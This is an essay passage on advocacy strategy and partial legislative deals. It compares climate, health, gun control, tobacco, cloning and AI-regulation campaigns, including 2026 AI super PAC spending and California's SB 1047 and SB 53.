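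Other scholars doubted that organisation was to blame. The sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) and found that those with a formal, centralised structure won more often. Piven and Cloward were also writing about people with an unusual kind of power. Welfare claimants can overwhelm a welfare office, but people worried about carbon emissions or a future virus usually have no comparable leverage. They can block a road, but to win sixty senators they need other voters in particular states to act with them. Piven and Cloward also warned that organisations tend to keep doing whatever their funders will pay for, and that warning applies more widely, including to groups with no members.

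### The climate bill of 2009

By the 2000s, several of the big environmental groups wanted Congress to limit carbon emissions through cap and trade. Under this system, the government sets a limit on total emissions, lowers it over time, and issues permits up to that limit. Companies can trade the permits, so those that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell the permits they no longer need. In 1990 Congress had adopted a similar system for the pollution that causes acid rain, with support from a Republican president, and emissions had fallen further and at lower cost than expected.

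The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which went public in January 2007, tried to repeat that success. It brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council and other large groups. Members paid $100,000 a year in dues, and their leaders negotiated at length over how fast emissions should fall and which industries would get free allowances. On 15 January 2009, five days before President Obama took office, USCAP published a detailed blueprint for a law. The strategy relied on the executives' support to bring in Republican votes.

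The companies had less to lose from these talks than the environmentalists did. A firm such as Duke Energy could help write a bill that suited it and still belong to trade associations that lobbied against that bill. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they had agreed to, or the coalition would fall apart, so they could not mobilise their supporters to demand something tougher. Skocpol argues that this is why they kept making concessions.

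The House passed the bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. The Clerk of the House records the vote on 26 June 2009, though Skocpol dates it to 29 June. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats against. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*, the bill would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050.

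Members of Congress then went home for the summer and faced opposition from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that had begun in February and eventually had about 900 local groups. Its supporters filled town hall meetings to denounce the climate bill and Obama's health reforms. Opponents' advertisements said the climate bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. The EPA estimated $80 to $111, according to the energy policy institute EESI (2009). But in a poll that May, only 24 per cent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant, so few voters could have corrected such claims. One compromise after another collapsed in the Senate, and in July 2010 Harry Reid, the majority leader, gave up without bringing a bill to a vote.

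### What the health campaign bought with its money

The same Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law that was just as complicated and opposed by the same protesters. Skocpol attributes part of the difference in outcome to how the two campaigns prepared.

In 2008 the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies had to choose between two proposals. FamiliesUSA, an established consumer group, offered to promote health reform in fifteen swing states. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a new coalition of unions, community groups and consumer groups, planned to work in all fifty to reach the districts of nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already supported reform but might waver. Atlantic chose HCAN and gave it $27 million. HCAN raised about $47 million in total, including $9 million in dues from its member organisations. Each organisation on its steering committee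 had to commit two staff members and at least $500,000 in money and other resources, and agree to the same detailed principles.

Climate campaigners had far more to spend. Foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new climate foundation, for work around the world and not just on the American bill. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had a budget of roughly $80 million to $100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, which started only after the House vote, spent about $50 million on advertising while the Senate considered the issue.

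These groups did have some local organisers. Clean Energy Works reportedly had about 200 in 28 states, but much of their work was mobilising people for press events rather than organising them to act together for years. The advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" and avoided discussing the bill's contents. USCAP's members and congressional staff handled those, and nobody expected local supporters to have a view on free allowances.

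The difference mattered most in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts and the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate vote. HCAN gave up its main demand, a public insurance plan that would compete with private ones, but its affiliates kept pressing House Democrats to pass what was left, and Congress did so in March. No comparable network was pushing for any climate bill. Piven and Cloward would probably have recognised an organisation with a wealthy patron dropping its most radical demand, but HCAN still had people in enough districts to be useful afterwards.

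It is hard to say how useful HCAN's work was. The Washington insiders whom Skocpol interviewed dismissed it, but she thinks they owed their victory to it, because HCAN's local groups were pressing dozens of wavering Democrats when Congress might have given up. Her view is plausible, but she infers it from one successful campaign and one failed one, which differed in much besides organisation.

### Would a network have saved the climate bill?

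Writing in Grist, Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a history of the bill and then joined EDF, accused Skocpol of hindsight bias. He wrote that the campaigners had always wanted an outside push to go with the inside deal, but the 2008 election gave them a short opportunity and no time to build a movement. He considered USCAP the main reason the bill passed the House, and said that to blame it was to "shoot the horse that pulled hardest". However, HCAN had begun organising less than a year before Obama took office. It could move quickly because it joined up existing unions and community groups. Climate campaigners had fewer such groups to call on, and Pooley concedes that many of the environmental organisations with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them.

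The recession is another possible explanation. The Grist writer David Roberts thought the bill would have passed if the economy had held up, or if the filibuster had not required sixty votes. Skocpol points out that health reform passed during the same recession. This answer is weaker than it looks, because people afraid of losing their jobs had a new reason to want guaranteed health insurance and a new reason to worry about their electricity bills.

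Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in Grist that the Democrats' worst mistake was ruling out reconciliation for climate legislation. This process lets some budget measures pass the Senate by a simple majority, and Democrats had kept it available for health reform and used it to finish that legislation. Romm cites accounts that Reid told the heads of Duke Energy and EDF in March 2009 that he might use reconciliation for the climate bill, and that they talked him out of it. According to Pooley's history, Duke's chief executive saw the sixty-vote requirement as his guarantee that the bill would suit the company. If these accounts are right, the insider coalition helped preserve the rule that later defeated its own bill. But Skocpol replied, also in Grist, that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out the simple-majority route.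 Reid may therefore not have been able to use it anyway.

The sixty-vote rule also limits what the comparison with health reform can prove. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades and could pass with Democratic votes alone. The climate bill needed Republican votes to make up for Democrats from coal and oil states who were never going to support it. A network like HCAN could have steadied some nervous Democrats, but it is much harder to see how unions and liberal community groups could have protected a Republican senator from a Tea Party primary challenger. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, faced such a challenger in 2010 and abandoned the cause. A columnist in The Daily Beast concluded that no tactics or coalition could have passed the bill. Skocpol's study is more convincing in showing that the climate campaign lacked a network like HCAN than in showing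 that one would have been enough to pass the bill.

Congress eventually passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. All fifty Democratic senators voted for it under reconciliation and the vice-president broke the tie, which supports Romm's view that the threshold mattered greatly. The climate movement was larger by then, but the Democratic leader and Joe Manchin, a senator from coal-producing West Virginia, still negotiated the final text in private. The law mostly offered tax credits for clean power, factories and electric cars, and set no cap on emissions. Tax credits are easier to fit into a budget bill than new regulations are.

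In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to undo part of the 2022 law. They ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, while keeping support for nuclear power and batteries. Some of the law's supporters had expected new factories in Republican districts to protect it. Eighteen House Republicans asked their Speaker in 2024 not to repeal all the energy credits, but only two House Republicans voted against the 2025 bill.

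Skocpol wrote in 2013 that once a framework for reform becomes law, it is "hard to undo". That has proved truer of the health law. When Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017, people afraid of losing their insurance protested for months, and the repeal fell one vote short in the Senate. Few households would have noticed the loss of a tax credit for a wind farm. Skocpol had proposed making climate policy visible by sending every citizen an annual cheque from carbon revenues. The events of 2025 strengthen the case for that idea, although cheques alone would not have won the sixty votes needed in 2010.

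### Gun control before and after 2012

Gun control campaigners found before climate campaigners did that majority support in polls does not bring people to meetings. Most Americans have long supported stricter rules on gun sales, but for decades gun owners were far better organised than gun control supporters. The National Rifle Association had millions of members and a network of local clubs, while the main gun control groups had offices in Washington and mailing lists.

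The political scientist Kristin Goss argued in *Disarmed* (2006) that this was partly because of how the early groups defined the problem. Most gun killings involved handguns, which were easy to carry across state lines, so the groups that formed in the 1970s reasoned that only a strict national law would work. Many of their leaders wanted to ban handguns altogether. This made sense as policy, but Congress was never likely to pass such a ban, and the focus on national law left local volunteers with little to do. When campaigners proposed a state ban in Massachusetts in 1976, voters rejected it by more than two to one. Goss contrasts this with the campaigns against smoking and abortion, which grew through small local victories that gave supporters a reason to stay involved.

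She had other explanations too. Gun control groups struggled to find foundations and other patrons to support them through lean years. They also presented guns as a crime problem for experts, when presenting them as a threat to children might have brought in more parents. Their opponents made local organising harder by persuading most states to bar cities from passing their own gun laws.

An insider strategy did win some restrictions in these years. Congress passed the Brady Act in 1993, after nearly seven years of lobbying, and required background checks on people who bought guns from licensed dealers. But when Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons the following year, it limited the ban to ten years, and no movement was strong enough to get it renewed in 2004.

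In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The next day Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. Four months later a Senate measure to extend background checks to private sales at gun shows and online got 54 votes, six short of what it needed. Moms Demand Action then set up chapters in every state and worked on state laws, the policies of shops and restaurants, and local elections, which older groups had mostly failed to do. It joined a coalition of mayors to form Everytown for Gun Safety, to which Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, pledged $50 million in 2014. That November, voters in Washington State approved background checks on nearly all gun sales.

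Goss later wrote that much of what she had found missing had begun to appear, including patrons, local chapters and more modest goals. Congress passed a limited gun safety law in 2022 with fifteen Republican votes in the Senate. The new chapters do not fully explain its passage, since a gunman had killed nineteen children in Uvalde, Texas, a month earlier and the National Rifle Association was weak after years of scandal. More than half the states have also loosened their laws to let adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit. Everytown does not fit a simple contrast between money and members, because a billionaire's money helped pay for its membership.

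### AI money in the 2026 elections

As Congress began work on national rules for AI, companies and their critics put far more money into elections than most people would have expected a few years before. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a watchdog group traces the method to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built up a huge fund, spent it against candidates who favoured regulation, and gave money to allies in both parties.

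Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to do the same for AI. It wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Public First followed a few months later to counter it and support stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead its nonprofit arm, Public First Action (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In February the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to that nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (KERA News, 2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections.

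The side that favours regulation outspent its opponents at first. By late June, groups that Fortune (2026) calls "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million from the "pro-innovation" groups.

Much of this money went to one race. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He then ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. By Sataua's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one of its best-known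 critics out of Congress but did not gain an obvious ally.

In *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics written after the primary, Leicht uses the race to argue that concentrated money defeats itself. When a cause has only a few funders, its opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and spend in the same districts. The opponents don't need to match the spending, because they benefit so much from the attention. Each side also has to oppose the other's favourites to avoid looking weak, which makes every race they enter a fight about AI. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no position on AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also found that the spending had made AI more visible to voters, much as Schattschneider would have predicted.

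The New York race is not very strong evidence for this. Leicht describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start, so the money may have changed little in either direction. Public First was also formed in response to Leading the Future. Leicht acknowledges the best argument of Public First's supporters, that if nobody had defended Bores, Leading the Future would have acquired Fairshake's reputation for ending careers.

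After the primary, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was about $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

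Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent more than $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so some of these candidates would probably have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

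Success rates are also a poor guide to these groups' power. Leading the Future claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois in the spring, according to Fox News. Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that most of those wins were expected. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White argues that much of these groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and as Wolton pointed out, when a threat works there is no spending to count. Lawmakers may be less afraid after November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

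Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night, as Stan reports. People can see a data centre from the road and vote against it, which makes it as easy to organise around as the freeze resolutions were in Vermont. These voters would not necessarily turn out for rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Someone who objects to a data centre's effect on her electricity bill may have no opinion about safety plans.

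Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom care about safety, to become very rich as the companies go public. He wants them to fund many separate groups with different politics, so that opponents have no single target and every kind of politician can find a group to talk to. This might well reduce the counter-spending. But a dozen groups that answer to donors in San Francisco would not give a senator from Ohio many more constituents to hear from than two would. Atlantic Philanthropies and Bloomberg faced a similar choice about what to fund, and both put a good part of their money into local organising.

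## Accepting or refusing a partial deal

A partial bill can look like a good deal to a campaign's lobbyists and a sell-out to its organisers, even when both want the same law in the end. Many coalitions split over such a bill. The unions and community groups in HCAN stayed together when the health bill lost its public insurance plan, and pressed for what was left.

Some of these quarrels are about principle, but more of them than the people involved tend to admit come from different forecasts. Insiders and outsiders disagree about how much the partial bill is worth, how likely a stronger law is later, and whether accepting the partial bill would hurt the chances of passing the stronger one.

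### An invented offer

Suppose the makers of DNA printers face a campaign to license them, and offer to support a federal bill that requires background checks on buyers but no licence. The campaign's lobbyist values a full licensing law at 100 and the background checks at 30. If the campaign refuses, she thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of getting the full law within ten years. If it accepts, volunteers will stop campaigning and Congress will consider the matter closed, so the chance drops to 5 per cent.

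Accepting brings a certain 30 plus a 5 per cent chance of the other 70, for an expected value of 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 33.5. Refusing brings a 25 per cent chance of 100, for an expected value of 25, so she recommends accepting.

The campaign's chief organiser can make the same calculation correctly and reach the opposite conclusion. If he thinks the background checks are worth only 20, accepting is worth 24 and refusing is worth 25. Or he may agree that the checks are worth 30 but put the chance of a full law at 40 per cent, because three city councils have just backed the campaign. If the lobbyist's other figures stay the same, refusing is better whenever that chance is above 33.5 per cent.

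They may also disagree about the drop from 25 to 5, which loses the campaign 14 points in this example. Many insiders believe that a first law makes a second one easier. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) cites Lyndon Johnson, who repeatedly weakened the Civil Rights Act of 1957 to get it through the Senate because he believed that passing any bill mattered more than what it contained. Congress did pass much stronger laws in 1964 and 1965. But the civil rights movement was growing throughout those years, so it is hard to say how much the 1957 law helped.

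Now suppose that two states already license the machines, that the campaign values those laws at 15, and that the federal bill would cancel them. Refusing keeps the state laws in the 75 per cent of cases where no full federal law passes, so it is now worth 25 + 0.75 × 15 = 36.25. Accepting is still worth 33.5, so the lobbyist should now recommend refusing, even though the background checks are as good as before. Clauses that cancel state laws have been central to fights over food, chemicals and AI.

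The calculation is simplified. It assumes that a bill passes once the campaign accepts it, which no lobbyist can promise, and that the manufacturers never return with a better or worse offer. It also assumes that the coalition makes one decision, when in practice half of it may accept the bill while the other half fights it. It leaves out time, although 30 points now may save people who would die waiting for the 100. It also adds up gains and losses without distinguishing between the people affected.

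The figures are also guesses, and someone who has already decided can choose ones that support his decision. The calculation is still useful because it shows members of a divided coalition which guess they disagree about.

### Why some advocates considered a deal with the tobacco companies

Cigarettes are a harmful product, not a new technology, but the 1997–98 attempt to settle with their makers is unusually well documented, partly because the people who fell out over it kept writing about it.

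In *Smoke in Their Eyes*, Michael Pertschuk describes reading a peace plan that the historian Richard Kluger proposed in a Sunday newspaper in April 1996. Pertschuk had worked on the first cigarette warning labels as a Senate aide and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Under Kluger's plan, Congress would protect the cigarette companies from lawsuits over the harm their products had done. In return, the companies would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), larger warnings, limits on marketing to the young and a doubled federal tax.

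In more than 35 years, Pertschuk had never imagined the industry would agree to such terms. Advocates had won from Congress "only what the industry had chosen to give up". Immunity was galling, but it seemed a fairly small concession by comparison, since three decades of lawsuits had not yet made the companies pay a cent to any victim.

But in some earlier bargains with the tobacco industry, accepting a weak law did make a stronger one less likely. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, trace the old federal limit on state and local cigarette advertising rules to the 1965 law that required warnings on packets. The warnings also gave the companies a defence in court. In 1970 health advocates helped to get cigarette advertisements off television and radio, which meant broadcasters no longer had to run free antismoking messages in reply. Those messages had been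 hurting the industry more than its own advertisements helped it.

The tobacco companies were ready to negotiate in 1996 because of a new kind of lawsuit. Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, had sued them in May 1994 to recover what the state spent treating poor smokers. Juries had tended to blame smokers for their own illnesses, but they could hardly blame taxpayers for the treatment costs. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued.

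### Who spoke for the health groups

On 3 April 1997, the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met secretly with several state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers, the general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, also attended. He had been the chief Washington lobbyist for the cancer, heart and lung associations for more than fifteen years.

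Myers's colleagues did not know he was going to meet the industry. Health groups had agreed the previous October not to enter a deal with it, according to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in California who became the deal's best-known opponent. He said this in a Multinational Monitor interview, *What's Good for Tabacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998). In *Tobacco Settlement*, a column written during the talks, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that Myers had been planning strategy with the coalition while secretly meeting the industry.

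Myers denied that he was representing the movement, but Nader answered that Myers could not control the impression he gave. The White House had told the health coalition that President Clinton would not approve a settlement without its consent. An agreement was therefore worth more to the companies if a leading health advocate had been present at the talks, whatever Myers said there.

Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) present the other side fairly, although Bloch held a post in the coalition that fought the deal. Advocates could not stop the talks, and Myers's defenders thought it better to have an experienced lawyer there to speak for public health. Others replied that no single person could represent such a varied movement, and a majority thought that health groups should not negotiate secretly with the industry at all.

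The defence is a good reason for attending the talks, but a much weaker one for hiding them from colleagues who would later have to persuade their members to accept the result. Washington Monthly's writer, who sympathised with Myers, concedes that Myers failed to keep important advocates informed, and quotes an activist who said that when his organisation was silent, Glantz "filled the void". In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of Pertschuk's book, Stan Shatenstein faults the book for not addressing the subject he thinks it most needed to, Myers's unilateral decision to attend.

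More consultation would not have solved everything. The companies mainly wanted protection from lawsuits, and the right to sue belonged to sick smokers and their families, most of whom had never joined a health group. Even if the coalition had voted unanimously, it might not have been entitled to trade that right away. Advocates from 19 other countries also objected, because American companies sold most of their cigarettes abroad and the deal did not address those sales.

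### What the deal offered and what it cost

The negotiators announced their agreement on 20 June 1997. According to *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, Weissman's hostile but detailed account, the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop using cartoons and human figures in advertisements, and pay for antismoking campaigns. They would also pay fines if smoking among teenagers did not fall by 60 per cent in ten years.

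In return, the deal would end about forty state lawsuits and the pending class actions, make future suits very difficult to bring, and cap what the companies could have to pay. The FDA could not ban nicotine for twelve years and would have to follow a slow, trial-like procedure before making any change to cigarettes. Even the American Cancer Society, which was open to a settlement, called these hurdles "wholly unjustified". A federal judge had confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco only that April, so the negotiators were giving up something that advocates thought they had just won.

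Myers called the agreement the most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control anywhere. Weissman thought it was worth far less than it seemed. Because the payments were tax-deductible and spread over many years, he estimated their real cost to the industry at about $122 billion. The fines for teenage smoking were little more than five cents a packet. But he accepted that the companies would have to raise prices by 60 or 70 cents, which analysts expected to cut smoking by 10 to 15 per cent. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so a fall of that size would have saved many lives over time.

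The advocates disagreed even more about the chance of a better deal, and Pertschuk and Glantz each extrapolated from where he had worked. Pertschuk had spent his career watching Congress do nothing, while Glantz and his allies had spent the same years winning smoking bans from city councils. Glantz thought they won locally because a tobacco company can usefully spend only so much in a town, whereas its money counts for far more in national politics.

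Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, made the best argument for waiting. Six months earlier, a lawyer for the states had said it would be foolish not to settle. Since then, one company, Liggett, had made damaging admissions, and the FDA had won its ruling. If the movement's position was still improving, an offer that looked generous in June might look poor by December.

By the autumn there were two rival coalitions. ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association, said it would judge any bill as a whole. Save Lives, Not Tobacco had more than 350 member organisations, most of them state and local groups with little money, and rejected any special legal protection for the industry. Save Lives would not trade away the right to sue for any concession, so its position can't be expressed as a calculation of gains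 and losses.

Some insiders also opposed concessions, including C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA. Koop refused to be a spokesman for ENACT because he could not see why it was not asking for more. The American Medical Association belonged to ENACT, but its governing body of members voted against legal protection for the industry.

### How the McCain bill failed

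The agreement could take effect only if Congress turned it into law, and Clinton said in September 1997 that he could not accept it as written. In the spring of 1998 a Senate committee under John McCain approved a tougher version by 19 votes to 1, according to Publishers Weekly. According to CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement*, the bill required the companies to pay at least $516 billion and removed the agreement's protection from class actions, but capped their total liability at $6.5 billion a year.

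That April, the head of R.J. Reynolds declared the settlement dead, as The Independent reported, and other companies soon followed. The industry spent $40 million on advertisements that presented the bill as a tax increase.

On 21 May the Senate considered an amendment to remove the liability cap. McCain and Clinton opposed it because they feared it would endanger the bill, but Save Lives campaigned hard for it. An attempt to kill the amendment failed by 61 votes to 37. Joan Claybrook (1998), in *Statement by Public Citizen President Joan Claybrook on the Senate Vote*, welcomed "a major victory for public health".

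However, 37 of those 61 senators were Republicans, and several wanted no bill at all. California Healthline's *Senate Strips Big Tobacco Liability Provisions* quotes Scott Ballin of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, who warned that senators could vote against immunity to look tough and then feel safe to "kill the entire bill". House members had used their freeze votes in much the same way before approving the MX missile.

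The bill died four weeks later. On 17 June supporters needed 60 votes to end debate and got 57, with 42 against, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*. A second vote, on a budget rule, sent the bill back to committee.

Pertschuk concludes that the "killing blows" came from the movement's own leaders. Bloch and colleagues mostly blame the industry, the Republican leadership and Congress, though they admit that the advocates' failure to unite did harm. The order of events is evidence against part of Pertschuk's account, because the companies had walked out in April, before the vote on the liability cap, and they objected to the cost of the bill as well as to the loss of protection. Congress also seems unlikely to have passed the original June agreement, since earlier that year only 19 senators had opposed a nonbinding resolution against immunity. Advocates who accepted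 the agreement could therefore have ended up with nothing anyway.

His criticism is much stronger when applied to the last weeks. By then, Glantz himself said afterwards, the bill gave the FDA clear authority, raised taxes and contained nothing bad. He had not thought such a bill could win a Senate majority, and if anyone had predicted it six months earlier, he said, "I would have thought you were nuts". But the health groups distrusted each other too much to unite behind it.

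His assessment of the bill was generous. Senators had also limited the fees of lawyers who sued tobacco companies, and had diverted much of the money to a tax cut for married couples. Bloch and colleagues call the fee limit a devastating blow to opponents of immunity. A united movement might have found the three missing votes, but only two Democrats had voted no, so it would have had to win over more Republicans while their leaders and the industry's advertisements pushed them to oppose the bill.

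### What the refusal brought

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the tobacco companies on narrower terms that did not need approval from Congress. Oncology NEWS International's *Activists Worry That Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much* reports that the companies agreed to pay $206 billion, take down billboards, give up cartoon characters, publish documents from the lawsuits and fund a $1.45 billion foundation for antismoking education. Four other states had already settled for a total of about $36 billion. Together, the settlements came to roughly two-thirds of what the companies had offered in 1997, and this time the companies got no protection from suits by smokers.

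The settlement left out important parts of the 1997 deal. It did nothing about FDA regulation and set no fines on the companies for teenage smoking. It did not oblige the states to spend the money on reducing tobacco use, and many used it to fill potholes and balance budgets. Eight attorneys general had negotiated the terms with the companies, and Derthick records complaints that this agreement, too, was made in private to suit the parties. But Philip Morris immediately raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a packet, so about a year and a half after the 1997 deal, smokers faced much of the price increase it would have caused.

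Settling one state at a time had advantages that neither camp seems to have planned. The early settlements entitled each state to any better terms that a later state obtained, so when Florida got rid of its tobacco billboards, Mississippi did too. Lawyers could also correct one another's mistakes. Minnesota's settlement opened some 30 million documents to the public, including many of the most damaging ones, which the 1997 deal would have let the companies keep hiding.

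Glantz was wrong about the FDA, though. He did not expect the agency to lose in the Supreme Court, but in 2000 the court ruled five to four that Congress had never given it authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority only in June 2009, in a law that Philip Morris supported. The law lets the FDA reduce nicotine but not eliminate it, whereas the 1997 deal would have allowed a ban from 2009. The deal's procedural hurdles might have made a ban impossible in practice, but the law advocates got after twelve years was weaker on this point than the deal they had rejected.

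Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, compared the 1997 terms with what had happened since. They found that, apart from FDA regulation, advocates had obtained many of the same policies and several that went further. Glantz was not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the lists of policies. The comparison can't show how many people started smoking or died during the delay.

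On balance, refusing the 1997 deal turned out better than the deal's supporters had predicted, but it left cigarettes without federal regulation for more than a decade. Glantz and colleagues also criticize how health groups negotiated the 2009 law, and their criticism applies to any long negotiation. The groups had settled the basic terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to dominate for a long time, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election, when they might have got more.

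### Human cloning and the missing middle

In the tobacco case, both camps at least agreed on what counted as progress. When Congress debated human cloning, two camps wanted different bans, and each blocked the other's.

Scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Almost everyone in Congress wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Members disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells. Anti-abortion groups wanted to ban both. Patients' groups and scientists wanted to ban reproductive cloning but protect research cloning, which they hoped would lead to new treatments.

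On 31 July 2001 the House rejected a ban limited to reproductive cloning and passed a total ban, which President Bush supported, by 265 to 162. In the Senate, Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu sponsored a total ban, while Dianne Feinstein, Orrin Hatch and others sponsored one that allowed cloning for research. Neither side could count on 60 votes, and in June 2002 the party leaders failed to agree on how to debate the two bills. The House passed the total ban again in 2003, but the Senate again did not. In 2007, after Democrats took over the House, their leaders brought up a reproductive-only ban, which failed by 204 to 213.

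Both sides wanted to ban cloning a child, but supporters of a total ban considered the narrower bill worse than no law. It would have let laboratories create cloned embryos and made it a crime to let any of them develop into a child, so these supporters believed it would have required the embryos' destruction. They also thought that once laboratories had cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Many scientists likewise considered a total ban worse than no law. When each side sees the other's bill this way, both can prefer a stalemate to any bill on offer, even though they share a goal.

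All members of the president's bioethics council opposed cloning to produce children. In 2002, ten of the seventeen proposed a compromise that would ban it and place a four-year moratorium on research cloning while the country debated the research. Congress did not take up the proposal. Because of a similar dispute, the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005 instead of a proposed treaty against reproductive cloning.

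No federal law bans human cloning. Congress forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, the FDA says anyone trying to clone a person would need its permission, and some states have bans of their own. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, probably because it is difficult and dangerous and almost no reputable scientist wants to try. The stalemate has so far done little harm on the point where the two sides agreed. Supporters of the total ban lost more, because in 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, which the House bills would have made a crime.

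### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, the governor vetoed the stronger AI bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut a model down, and assess its risks, with outside auditors checking their work.

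Wiener had already made concessions. One of the amendments described in Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, instead of the "reasonable assurance" demanded in earlier drafts. The writer Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". At least 165 companies and organisations still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that he called it well-intentioned but objected that it did not consider where AI systems were being used. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to pressure from industry and national Democratic leaders.

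Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown mechanism. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener himself advertised that the bill created no liability for harm.

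Legislators then weakened SB 53 further. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine for violations linked to a catastrophe from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Before the signing, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that, without audits, enforcement would depend heavily on company insiders speaking up.

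Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored the weaker bill. This made sense after the veto. Newsom had shown what he would not sign and would be governor until January 2027, so a stronger law had almost no chance before then. There was also no mass movement behind SB 1047 whose members might have stopped campaigning after a partial victory.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure and avoided what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also had little to lose, since it already published a safety policy, and Wiener's office promoted the bill as a way to turn such voluntary commitments into law and create "a level playing field", according to the California State Senate. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore weak evidence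 of how much the law improves safety.

SB 53 may still make stronger rules easier to win. Transformer points out that published policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues an AI company. If courts use them that way, some of the liability Wiener gave up could return without a new statute.

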